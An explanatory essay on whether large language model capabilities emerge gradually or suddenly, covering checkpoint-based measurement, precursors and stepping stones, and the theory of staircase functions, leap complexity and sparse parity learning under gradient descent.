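# Do Large Language Model Capabilities Arrive Step by Step or All at Once?

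## What it means for a capability to arrive gradually or suddenly

Large language models are computer programs that predict text. They acquire abilities such as translating, adding numbers and writing code by training on an enormous body of text, without developers programming each ability separately. Whether these capabilities arrive gradually or suddenly is an open question. A model may learn simpler things first and build the harder ones out of them, so that someone who knew what to look for could see an ability coming. Or it may go from failure to competence with nothing useful in between.

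Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the field's central dispute has been about whether test scores rise slowly or jump. They add that a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicist Philip Anderson's sense, in which new properties appear at a higher level of complexity. Long and useful preparation can precede a sudden jump in scores and be absent before a smooth rise.

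### Training in outline

A program first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better prediction.

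The model's predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small research model has millions of them, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. The weights start out random. At each step of training, the computer measures the loss on a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower it, and makes that change. This procedure is called gradient descent. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end up with different abilities. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and outsiders learn nearly everything they know about the course of training by testing these checkpoints in sequence.

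Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, and these proportions are its attention pattern. A feature is a property of the text that the activations represent, such as whether a noun is plural. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together perform an identifiable computation.

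A capability is a task that a model can do reliably, as judged by a stated test and threshold. Both must be stated because researchers choose very different ones. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, mostly use a single prompt and check whether the model's most probable next token is correct. One such prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model should predict 9. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, give models 91 small tasks and record when accuracy on each first passes a fixed level, such as 80%. The same model could acquire "copying" at different points in training under the two tests.

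### Three senses of "suddenly"

Emergence is the appearance of a capability that was absent before, where "before" can mean different things, such as earlier in the same training run. Baherwani and colleagues tracked this kind of change in Pythia, a family of open models published with their checkpoints. In the counting task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

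"Before" may also mean in smaller models, as in the most widely used definition, which Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022. The comparison is between separate, finished models that differ in size or in the computing power used to train them. *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, in Quanta Magazine, retells a standard example, three-digit addition. Smaller versions of GPT-3 failed at it, but the version with 13 billion parameters succeeded. Another model, LaMDA, succeeded at 68 billion.

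A third comparison, and the one the public mostly sees, is between successive releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved its hardest network, while the two later models solved it in every completed run. Such a jump is real but hard to interpret, because releases can differ in size, data and training method at once, and the test shows only the end of each run.

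Here too, how sudden the gain looks depends on the choice of score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, which AISI divides into 32 steps and expects to take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, The Decoder reported. Full break-ins were therefore new, but the step count shows a large improvement on what earlier models could already do. A newer checkpoint of the same model then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that no earlier model had solved, which led AISI to remark that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

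These comparisons are easy to confuse because one can look like another. Baherwani and colleagues compared existing Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The counting skill arrived at different times in different runs, on average earlier in the larger models. By the end of training, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes had acquired it, but some small models had not. Someone who tested only one finished model per size could therefore see failure below a certain size and success above it, and might conclude that the skill requires a minimum size, when some of the small models may only have needed more training.

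### Four questions about one rise

The sharpness of a score's rise from low to high is how narrow a stretch of training or scale the rise occupies. A table of emergence times doesn't show how sharp each rise was, because even a score that climbs slowly over a whole training run passes 50% at some particular checkpoint.

A precursor is anything measurable that forms before the capability, such as an easier skill, a feature, or an attention pattern. The term describes only the order in which they form. For example, a model will probably learn to close its quotation marks before it can solve equations, so closing quotation marks counts as a precursor of solving equations even if it doesn't help the model learn to solve them.

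A stronger claim is that the capability depends on the precursor, meaning that the capability would not have appeared, or would not work, without it. A different claim, also stronger, is that the precursor reduced the amount of training the model needed to reach the capability. A stepping stone is a precursor that can itself be learned and that reduces the training needed to learn the later capability.

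Learning one skill can speed up the learning of another that does not logically depend on it. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) trained a model on three-digit addition, treating each digit of the answer as a separate skill. The model reached the target loss on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when trained on the ones and tens digits together than when trained on the ones digit alone, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens.

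The reverse can also happen. A capability might depend on two halves of a computation, neither of which improves any prediction until the other is in place. Gradient descent then doesn't favor building either half first, so neither serves as a stepping stone.

Sharpness and stepping stones vary independently, which leaves four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | With a stepping stone | Without one |
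|---|---|---|
| **Sharp rise** | A test contains only sums that need a carry, such as 47 + 38. The model first learns to add each column separately, answers 75, and scores zero. With the columns in hand it soon learns to carry, and the score leaps. | The right answer is "yes" if an even number of three particular switches, out of thirty, are on. Knowing one or two of the three gives no better than a coin toss. The model guesses until it finds all three. |
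| **Smooth rise** | The test mixes sums with and without carries. Column addition solves the easy ones, then the model gets the carry right in more and more cases, and the score climbs throughout. | A quiz asks for 200 capital cities. The model memorises them one at a time, and knowing the capital of Peru is no help with the capital of Chad. |

In both addition examples, the model learns to add columns before it learns to carry. Much of the difference between the curves comes from which sums the examiner put on the test. The two sharp cases produce the same graph for quite different reasons. The final score can't distinguish them, so the examiner would have to test column addition separately.

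### The limit set by checkpoint spacing

Suppose a model scores 5% on a test after training on 100 billion tokens and 90% after 120 billion, and no copy was saved in between. The rise may have taken all 20 billion tokens or only a few million. Either is consistent with the two scores, so we can only put an upper limit on how long the rise took. Calling it "sudden" then means that it was too fast for us to measure with the saved copies.

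That limit is much tighter in some studies than in others. The Pythia models come with 154 checkpoints, saved at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A jump between two neighbouring checkpoints in that last group takes up at most 0.7% of the run. Baherwani and colleagues date emergence to the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first successful one, so for most of training their dates could be off by 500 steps either way.

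Liu and colleagues used more widely spaced checkpoints, about 20 from the first trillion tokens of each model. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 50 billion apart. The wide spacing matters less for their purpose because they studied the order in which skills appear rather than how sharply they appear. But it can also hide that order. Two skills that cross the threshold between the same two checkpoints count as tied, and the rule the researchers test, that a component skill should appear no later than the task built from it, treats a tie as agreement.

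Comparisons across model sizes also have gaps. Each of the five Pythia sizes is a little more than double the one below, and nobody knows how a model halfway between two of them would have performed. Public releases can be separated by months of training that outsiders don't see. Developers have started to account for such gaps in their safety policies. One company's policy includes "early warning" tests, which the company may run more often if progress reduces a "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores that policy 10% on evaluation frequency because the company never defines the buffer or what determines how often the tests run.

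### What would count as evidence

To show that a rise is sharp, a researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints and preferably more than one way of scoring. The researcher also needs to show each run separately. If ten runs each jump at a different moment, their average rises gradually even though no single run does.

A precursor is easier to establish, because researchers can measure something at every checkpoint and see whether it changes before the capability does. But that order is compatible with almost any causal explanation. The precursor may be an ingredient of the capability, a by-product of the same training data, or just easier to learn.

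Showing that a capability depends on an earlier step requires an intervention. Researchers can remove the supposed step and see whether the capability fails, or supply it early and see whether the capability arrives sooner. The timing of the removal matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that disabling a component in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not whether the component's formation caused the capability to develop.

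Baherwani and colleagues took the last Pythia checkpoint that failed a task and forced some of its attention heads to use the attention patterns of the next checkpoint, which succeeded. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint lacked those attention patterns but already had the rest of what the task required. This is good evidence that the capability depends on the patterns, but not that they were a stepping stone to it, because they appeared in the same narrow window of training as the capability.

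Researchers can also intervene throughout training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small circuit that continues repeated sequences, holding one part of it fixed from the start while the rest learned. The sudden change still occurred, but it took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. Supplying that part made the remaining rise steeper, which is another reason not to take a steep curve as a sign that nothing developed beforehand.

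The direct way to test whether an easier skill speeds up learning a harder one is to train once with the easier skill and once without it. Chen and colleagues did this with a puzzle in which each variable copies or negates another, so finding a value means following a chain of links. Training on the first three links in equal parts reached a given loss on the third in 35.9% fewer training steps than training on the third alone. Because the model practised all three together, the result leaves open whether the easier links have to come first.

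Experiments like these are expensive, and researchers have run them for only a few capabilities. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities in 2022. According to Berti and colleagues, for most of them nobody has yet shown an internal mechanism that explains the ability.

### Why it matters for dangerous abilities

Developers would want to know in advance if a model were going to acquire certain capabilities, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a weapon. Yet even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts among the main gaps in the evidence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a dangerous skill is harder to contain when it arrives without notice than when it develops along a predictable path. Sudden arrival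 also makes ordinary testing less reliable. If a little more training can add an ability, a test that finds no dangerous ability at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model.

A developer's options depend on which of the four combinations holds. The developer can extrapolate a smooth rise, with or without a stepping stone. If the rise is sharp and has no stepping stone, the developer can do little more than test more often and hope the jump comes before the last test. If a stepping stone precedes a sharp rise, the developer can test for it and treat its arrival as a warning, but only by knowing beforehand what the stepping stone is. In nearly all demonstrations so far, Barez and colleagues note, researchers worked out the mechanism in a finished model and only then traced its early signs back through the saved checkpoints.

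## Staircase functions and leap complexity: how simple parts make hard targets learnable

Nobody can list all the parts of a skill such as translation, so it is hard to check whether one skill made another easier for a language model to learn. Theorists avoid this problem by training small neural networks on artificial targets whose parts they know exactly. For these targets, they have a partly proved, partly conjectured rule that predicts training time from how the parts overlap.

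### A few relevant bits among many

The input is a row of d bits. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The network has to output a number, the target, which depends on only a few of the bits, and it isn't told which ones. The symbols z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on stand for the relevant bits, wherever they sit in the row. In most of the examples below, d is 100.

Every function of such bits equals a weighted sum of products of bits. Mathematicians call this sum the Fourier–Walsh expansion:

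h(z) = Σ_S c_S · ∏_{i∈S} z_i

The sum runs over all sets S of relevant bits, and the coefficient c_S is the average of h(z) times the product of the bits in S. For example, if +1 stands for true, logical "and" is ½(−1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂). A single product of bits is a parity, like the earlier puzzle of the three switches. It equals +1 when an even number of its bits are −1.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four bits:

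- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first is a staircase function, meaning its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit to those before it. A network can represent either target about equally well, and a learner with unlimited computing power would need a similar number of examples for both. Gradient descent learns the first target much faster, even though the first target contains all of the second.

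### What the first gradient contains

The reason is the size of the gradient at the start of training. In a two-layer network, each first-layer neuron multiplies every input bit by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The first-layer weights start at random with a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d is 100. Training uses online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one fresh example at each step.

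The average gradient on a neuron's weight for bit i is proportional to the average of the target times x_i times the slope of σ at that neuron. If the target is a product of k bits and x_i is one of them, x_i cancels because x_i² = 1, leaving a product of the other k − 1 bits. The neuron correlates with that product only through its weights on those bits, and the correlation is about as large as the weights multiplied together, or d^(−(k−1)/2). If x_i is not one of the k bits, the product has k + 1 bits instead, and the gradient is smaller by a factor of d.

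For the four-bit product with d = 100, the gradient on each relevant weight is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The single term z₁ has no other bits to multiply, so the gradient on its weight is about 1.

In the staircase, the weight on z₁ grows immediately. The term z₁z₂ gives the weight on z₂ a gradient about as large as the weight on z₁, which starts at 0.1 and grows close to 1. The gradient for z₃ is the product of the weights on z₁ and z₂, so it starts at 0.01, rises to 0.1 once the weight on z₁ has grown, and reaches 1 once the weight on z₂ has grown too. The weight on z₄ follows in the same way. When the target is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, each weight can grow quickly only after the other three have grown, and all four start small.

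A gradient of 0.001 is also hard to detect. The gradient from a single example fluctuates by an amount of order 1, so it takes about a million examples (1/0.001²) to distinguish the average from the noise. In general, the number of examples needed is d^(k−1).

Abbe and colleagues reach the same answer with a rough calculation of how the weights move. Let η be the effective step size and T the number of steps. Random fluctuations move each weight by about η√T, which must stay below the weight's starting size of 1/√d or the noise will overwhelm the signal. For k above 2, ηT must reach about d^(k/2−1) before the steady pull of the gradient makes the relevant weights large. Meeting both conditions takes at least about d^(k−1) steps. Even the single term z₁ takes about d steps, because the noise condition forces the step size down to about 1/d.

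### The merged-staircase property

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) asked which targets a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. Their answer depends on the target's terms with non-zero coefficients. A target has the merged-staircase property if these terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit not found in earlier terms.

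"Merged" means that a term may build on several earlier terms at once. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property because every bit in its last term already appears in a single-bit term. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it because z₃z₄ introduces two new bits at once.

In the proof that the property is necessary, d grows without limit while the number of relevant bits stays fixed, so the starting weights, of size 1/√d, shrink to zero. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the gradient on the weight for z₂ is proportional to the weight for z₃, and vice versa. Both weights start at zero in this limit, so neither ever moves, whatever the learning rates. The same argument applies to every bit that the staircase does not reach.

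With a finite d, the weights start small instead of at zero, and the network eventually escapes. In simulations with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues removed one step from the four-step staircase, leaving z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and the network escaped after about d² = 10,000 examples. With two steps missing, it took about d^2.7 ≈ 250,000 examples. The ordering agrees with the theory, but simulations at a single value of d can't separate the exponent from constant factors.

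The property is only "nearly" sufficient because symmetry can prevent a network from learning a target that has it. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if we swap z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄. In the large-d limit, each neuron's weights on z₁ and z₂ therefore stay equal throughout training, as do its weights on z₃ and z₄. Such a network must give z₂z₃ the same coefficient as z₁z₃, so it cannot fit the target, which contains z₁z₃ but not z₂z₃.

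Such failures have measure zero, meaning that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero. In a simulation of the limit, training on z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ got stuck, but it succeeded after the researchers changed two of the coefficients slightly, from 1 to 0.99 and 1.01. These failures aren't necessarily rare in practice, though. Abbe and colleagues point out that symmetric targets arise naturally in applications.

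The main sufficiency theorem also uses an unusual network, whose activation function is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits. With three relevant bits, the degree is about 17 million. The result extends to more ordinary smooth activation functions with a technical caveat. For a plain staircase such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, it requires only mild conditions on the activation function and no exceptions for symmetry.

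A staircase helps only if the network can change its features during training. A linear method, which fits weights to a fixed list of features, needs about d^k examples for a target of degree k, whether or not the target includes the lower-degree terms. For the four-step staircase with d = 100, that is 100 million examples, up to a constant.

### Leap complexity

The merged-staircase property sorts targets into two groups. In the 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues replace it with a number, the leap. Let S₁, …, S_m be the sets of bits that appear in the target's terms, and let π be an order in which to take them. Then

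Leap(h) = min over π of max over i of | S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1)) |

The expression between the bars counts how many of a term's bits appear in no earlier term. Each order of the terms has a largest count, and the leap is the smallest of these across all orders. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, starting with the longer term adds three bits and then none, so the largest count is 3. Starting with z₁ adds one bit and then two, so the largest count is 2. The leap is therefore 2. Targets with the merged-staircase property are those with leap 1.

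The paper's main conjecture is that online SGD needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps. Each step updates d weights per neuron, so the total computing time is about d^max(leap, 2). The table applies the definition to five targets and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | New bits per term, in the best order | Leap | Steps | Steps at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d | 100 |
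| z₁ + z₂ + z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄ | 3, 1 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | d³ | 1 million |

The last target involves seven bits and a term of degree six, yet it is predicted to take as many steps to learn as the four-bit product, because the prediction depends only on the largest leap. The predicted step counts for the first two targets differ by at most logarithmic factors, so the merged-staircase property can be necessary for learning in strictly order-d steps even though a target with a leap of 2 takes hardly longer.

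The formula also shows how many steps an intermediate term saves. A product of 2k bits, z₁⋯z₂ₖ, has leap 2k and needs about d^(2k−1) steps. Adding the product of the first k bits gives z₁⋯zₖ + z₁⋯z₂ₖ, which has leap k. For k of at least 2, the exponent drops from 2k − 1 to k − 1. With d = 100 and k = 3, the number of steps falls from ten billion to ten thousand. A full staircase would need about a hundred.

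The added term is a stepping stone because it is part of the new target, so the network lowers its loss by learning it. If the target were z₁⋯z₂ₖ alone, the gradient would not particularly push the network towards learning the product of the first k bits.

### Inputs that are not bits

Abbe and colleagues also define the leap for Gaussian inputs, which are numbers drawn from a bell curve. Hermite polynomials replace the products of bits. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. A new variable now counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial, so He₃(z₁) has leap 3 although it involves only one variable. Adding a linear term to make He₁(z₁) + He₃(z₁) reduces the leap to 1. They trained five-layer networks on both targets with d = 500. The loss stayed on a plateau for He₃(z₁), while the linear term prevented the network from getting stuck.

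With Gaussian inputs, the leap can also depend on the choice of axes. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap 1 in its original axes. If we rotate the axes to u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the target becomes √2·u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2. Now u₂ appears only as a square, which makes the leap 2. A network whose starting weights favour no direction cannot benefit from the axes with the smaller leap, so the relevant number is the largest leap over all rotations.

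*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyzes a target that more closely resembles a neural network: the sum of two ReLU neurons that point in different directions. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The direction halfway between the two neurons has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. During training, the model learns the halfway direction first and only later distinguishes the two neurons.

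### A simulation with four terms

To see the leaps in one run, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 300 neurons on a target with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14:

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄

The input had 100 bits, and both layers were trained together with a constant step size. The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, so the conjecture predicts that learning them takes about d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, respectively.

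The test error stayed nearly flat for long stretches and fell quickly between them, as the network learned the terms in order. The researchers roughly estimated that the first term took about d steps, the next two about d³ each, and the last about d⁴. With d = 100, that is a hundred, a million, a million and a hundred million steps. The 14-bit product alone would have leap 14, and under the conjecture, learning it would take 100¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

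Deeper networks, with five layers, also learned in stages on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆, which has leap 3. The plateaus became more prominent as d increased from 50 to 400, because finding new bits takes up more of the run when d is larger.

In the main simulation, simpler terms in the target lead up to each harder one, but the error still falls in abrupt drops. A score based only on the 14-bit term would have stayed at zero for most of the run and then jumped, even though the network had found nine of the fourteen bits before the jump.

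### Steps in the loss at leap 1

Even a full staircase can produce a stepped curve. In the 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues tracked the coefficient of each term while a network with 100 inputs learned z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. The coefficients rose one after another, from the lowest degree to the highest. This order is visible in the total loss only if the rises are far enough apart. When they later trained a network with 50 inputs on the three-term version, the weights on all three relevant bits grew within 5,000 steps and no plateau was visible.

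Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, did obtain clear steps at leap 1. They trained two-layer networks on z₁ + z₁z₂ and on z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ with Gaussian inputs, and the loss fell in two steps for the first target and three for the second. But they saw these steps only when the inputs had very different variances. In the two-term case, the first input's variance was about a thousand times the second's. An input with a small variance contributes a weak signal that the network takes longer to learn, so the second drop comes well after the first. Changing the variances doesn't change the leap, so the shape of the loss curve depends on the scale of the data as well as on the leap.

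### What the theorems cover

The conjecture is much broader than what Abbe and colleagues have proved. It applies to fully connected networks of any reasonable size, with ±1 or Gaussian inputs, a random start that favours no direction, and ordinary online SGD. It excludes a measure-zero set of coefficients, for the reason the symmetric examples illustrate.

The 2023 theorems apply to two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs. The relevant variables must be individual inputs, not arbitrary directions. The theorems also assume an unusual training procedure, which finishes training the first layer before starting on the second and projects the first-layer weights back into a fixed range after each step. Without this projection, the weights could keep growing after the network had found the relevant inputs, because the second layer has not yet been trained to reduce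 the error. The simulation with four terms used neither modification, so they seem to matter more for the proof than for the learning.

For a single product of degree D, the researchers prove that the first layer finds the relevant inputs in about d^(D−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if the first layer of a sufficiently narrow network stops training too early, by more than a logarithmic factor, no choice of second-layer weights gives a useful approximation to the target, so the network has no usable partial solution during the plateau on this target.

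For targets with several terms, the proof requires that each term contain all of the previous one and add a leap of at least 2. The proof gives the right total time, which the largest leap determines. It gives the shorter times for the smaller leaps only if the step size changes during training and each leap is larger than the one before. The researchers prove the final stage, in which the second layer fits the target, only for sums of plain products such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and only with a specially chosen activation function. Their methods do not cover targets whose terms push the same weights in opposite directions.

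For ±1 inputs, the 2022 paper establishes which targets a two-layer network can learn in order-d steps, apart from measure-zero exceptions. Later work gives partial results for larger leaps. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) analyses a two-layer network that learns a product of k bits through sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The method needs batches of about d^(k−1) examples, the same power of d that the leap conjecture gives for the number of single-example steps.

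### A matching lower bound

The difficulty of learning a leap extends beyond neural networks to a broad class of algorithms, those in the correlational statistical query (CSQ) model. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x) times the target, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Gradient descent with noise added to its average gradient belongs to this class because it learns about the target only through such averages.

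For ±1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that an algorithm that makes n queries with tolerance τ fails with probability at least 1 − C·n·d^(−leap)/τ², where C depends on the target but not on d. If τ is fixed, the algorithm needs on the order of d^leap queries. This matches the conjectured total time of d^max(leap, 2) when the leap is at least 2.

The proof makes the problem easier by assuming that the algorithm already knows every bit that comes before the largest leap, L. Each remaining term still contains at least L unknown bits, which could occupy about d^L combinations of positions. Any query can correlate noticeably with only a small fraction of these combinations, so zero is within the tolerance for nearly every query, and a long run of zeros doesn't reveal where the missing bits are.

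For Gaussian inputs the proved bound is weaker, with an exponent of half the leap, though Abbe and colleagues expect the full exponent to hold. Online SGD also falls slightly outside the model, because it uses individual examples rather than noisy averages. The bound is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that SGD needs more steps as the leap grows. Algorithms outside the class can learn some high-leap targets far more efficiently.

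### When many inputs matter

All these results assume that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. The main difficulty is then finding those inputs, since combining them adds only a constant factor. If the number of relevant inputs grows with d, a low leap no longer guarantees that a target is easy.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple example. Take a target that contains each of the d bits as a separate term, plus one product of half of the bits. Its leap is 1 because every bit in the product already appears in a single-bit term. But the single-bit terms don't show which bits belong to the product. With d = 100, the network would still have to learn a parity of 50 bits, which is hard for statistical query algorithms and for certain gradient-based methods.

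Combining the relevant inputs can also take time when there are only three. In a simulation by Abbe and colleagues with Gaussian inputs and the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, a two-layer network quickly found the relevant inputs but then struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network reached a better fit sooner. The leap does not explain this difference, and the researchers leave the role of depth as an open question.

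Language models are even further from the theory. The bits in these experiments are independent and balanced, whereas words in a text depend heavily on one another and some are far more common than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists extending such exact accounts to the nonlinear networks used in practice as an open problem. No one has written a skill such as translation as a sum of terms, so we can't yet compute its leap.

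## Whether learnable tasks must come with intermediate steps

Under the leap conjecture, gradient descent pays a very high price for a large leap. Yet language models translate, write code and prove theorems. Some researchers conclude that these abilities must have come with steps. Their argument runs:

1. Gradient training cannot make large leaps at a feasible cost.
2. Language models learn complex abilities through gradient training.
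3. So something must have broken those abilities into small leaps: the training data, the supervision (what the model has to output during training) or the architecture (the design of the network).

If the argument works, we can know that intermediate steps exist without having found any. But "complex" has to mean that learning the ability without such steps would take a large leap, and many abilities that people find hard may not be complex in that sense. For example, memorising ten thousand facts is a lot of work, but a model can learn each fact separately.

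A task can also have parts that don't help gradient descent learn it. Poggio (2026) argues in *A Perspective* that any function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of functions that each take only a few inputs, and offers this as a reason training remains tractable. Parity has this structure, since we can multiply 32 bits together two at a time. But these partial products don't lower the loss, so gradient descent gains nothing from them.

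A more ambitious version of the argument is that training searches for short programs that explain the data. On this view, simple programs are steps toward more complex ones, and gradient descent moves from one to the next instead of searching at random. Researchers have found readable algorithms inside some trained networks, which supports the idea that training can produce something like a program. Proponents acknowledge that the claim about paths between programs is speculative, and nobody has yet defined what it means for two programs to be neighbours inside a network.

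### Sparse parity, a task without steps

Suppose the target is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 40 out of fifty, and a learner guesses bits 3, 17 and 41. The guess times the target equals x₄₀x₄₁, which averages zero, so a guess with two of the three bits right is no better than chance, as with the three switches earlier. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, by Barak, Edelman and colleagues, uses sparse parity, in which only a few of the bits matter, as its test case for this kind of search.

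About twenty examples usually contain enough information to identify the three relevant bits out of fifty, because there are only 19,600 possible choices and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the product becomes a sum in which only odd or even matters, so each example is a linear equation. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, then quickly finds the relevant bits from slightly more than d examples, however many bits are relevant.

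Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, whereas gradient descent mostly uses averages over them. Elimination also fails if some labels are wrong. Computer scientists believe that even when very few labels are wrong, the number of steps any method needs grows as d to a power proportional to k, the number of relevant bits.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) uses a bound from earlier work on how much the average gradient can depend on the target. If there are H possible targets, all uncorrelated, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most F²/H, where F limits the size of the model's own gradients. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, H is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the part of the gradient that depends on which bits are relevant is typically no more than about a billionth of F. The rest is the same for every target and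 can't help identify the relevant bits.

### Progress that the score does not show

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities with up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. For fifteen network set-ups, at every parity size and every batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least a fifth of trials succeeded within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. A small transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. In almost all set-ups, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. The exceptions were two wide networks with polynomial activation functions, whose error fell steadily from the start.

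The number of training steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the minimum for statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. The exponent was larger on larger problems.

The network does not appear to find the right bits by random search. If it did, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, and none did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Widening the network, which would give a random search more chances to succeed, stopped helping beyond a certain size.

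Instead, the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau. For the reason given in the previous section, the average gradient is slightly larger on them than on the other weights even at the start, and the differences accumulate. Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which this growth is easy to follow. It divides the inputs into k groups with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. The average gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other groups, and it is zero on every other weight.

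With three groups and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w follows dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The table gives the error for groups of 100 inputs, using a normal approximation for the combined effect of the 99 irrelevant inputs.

| Training time t | Relevant weights | Other weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 48.5% |
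| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0% |

Three quarters of the way through training, the relevant weights have quadrupled, but the network is still barely better than chance. The 99 other inputs in each group still drown out the relevant one, and the sign of the product is right only when the network gets exactly one group or all three right. Barak and colleagues prove that for three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

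In ordinary networks, the distance between the weights and their starting values grew during the plateau, and it distinguished a network that was learning a parity from one trained on noise. This distance can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant, so in this setting it could give advance warning of the drop in error.

The growing weights are a precursor, since the capability depends on them and growth in one weight makes the others grow faster. But I would not call them a stepping stone, because they don't make parity any faster to learn than its leap implies. The training time of about d^(k−1) already includes the time they take to grow. By contrast, adding a term for half of the bits to the target, as in the previous section, lowers the exponent. Hidden progress can therefore make a sudden rise predictable without explaining how a model could learn a task with a large leap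 in a practical amount of time.

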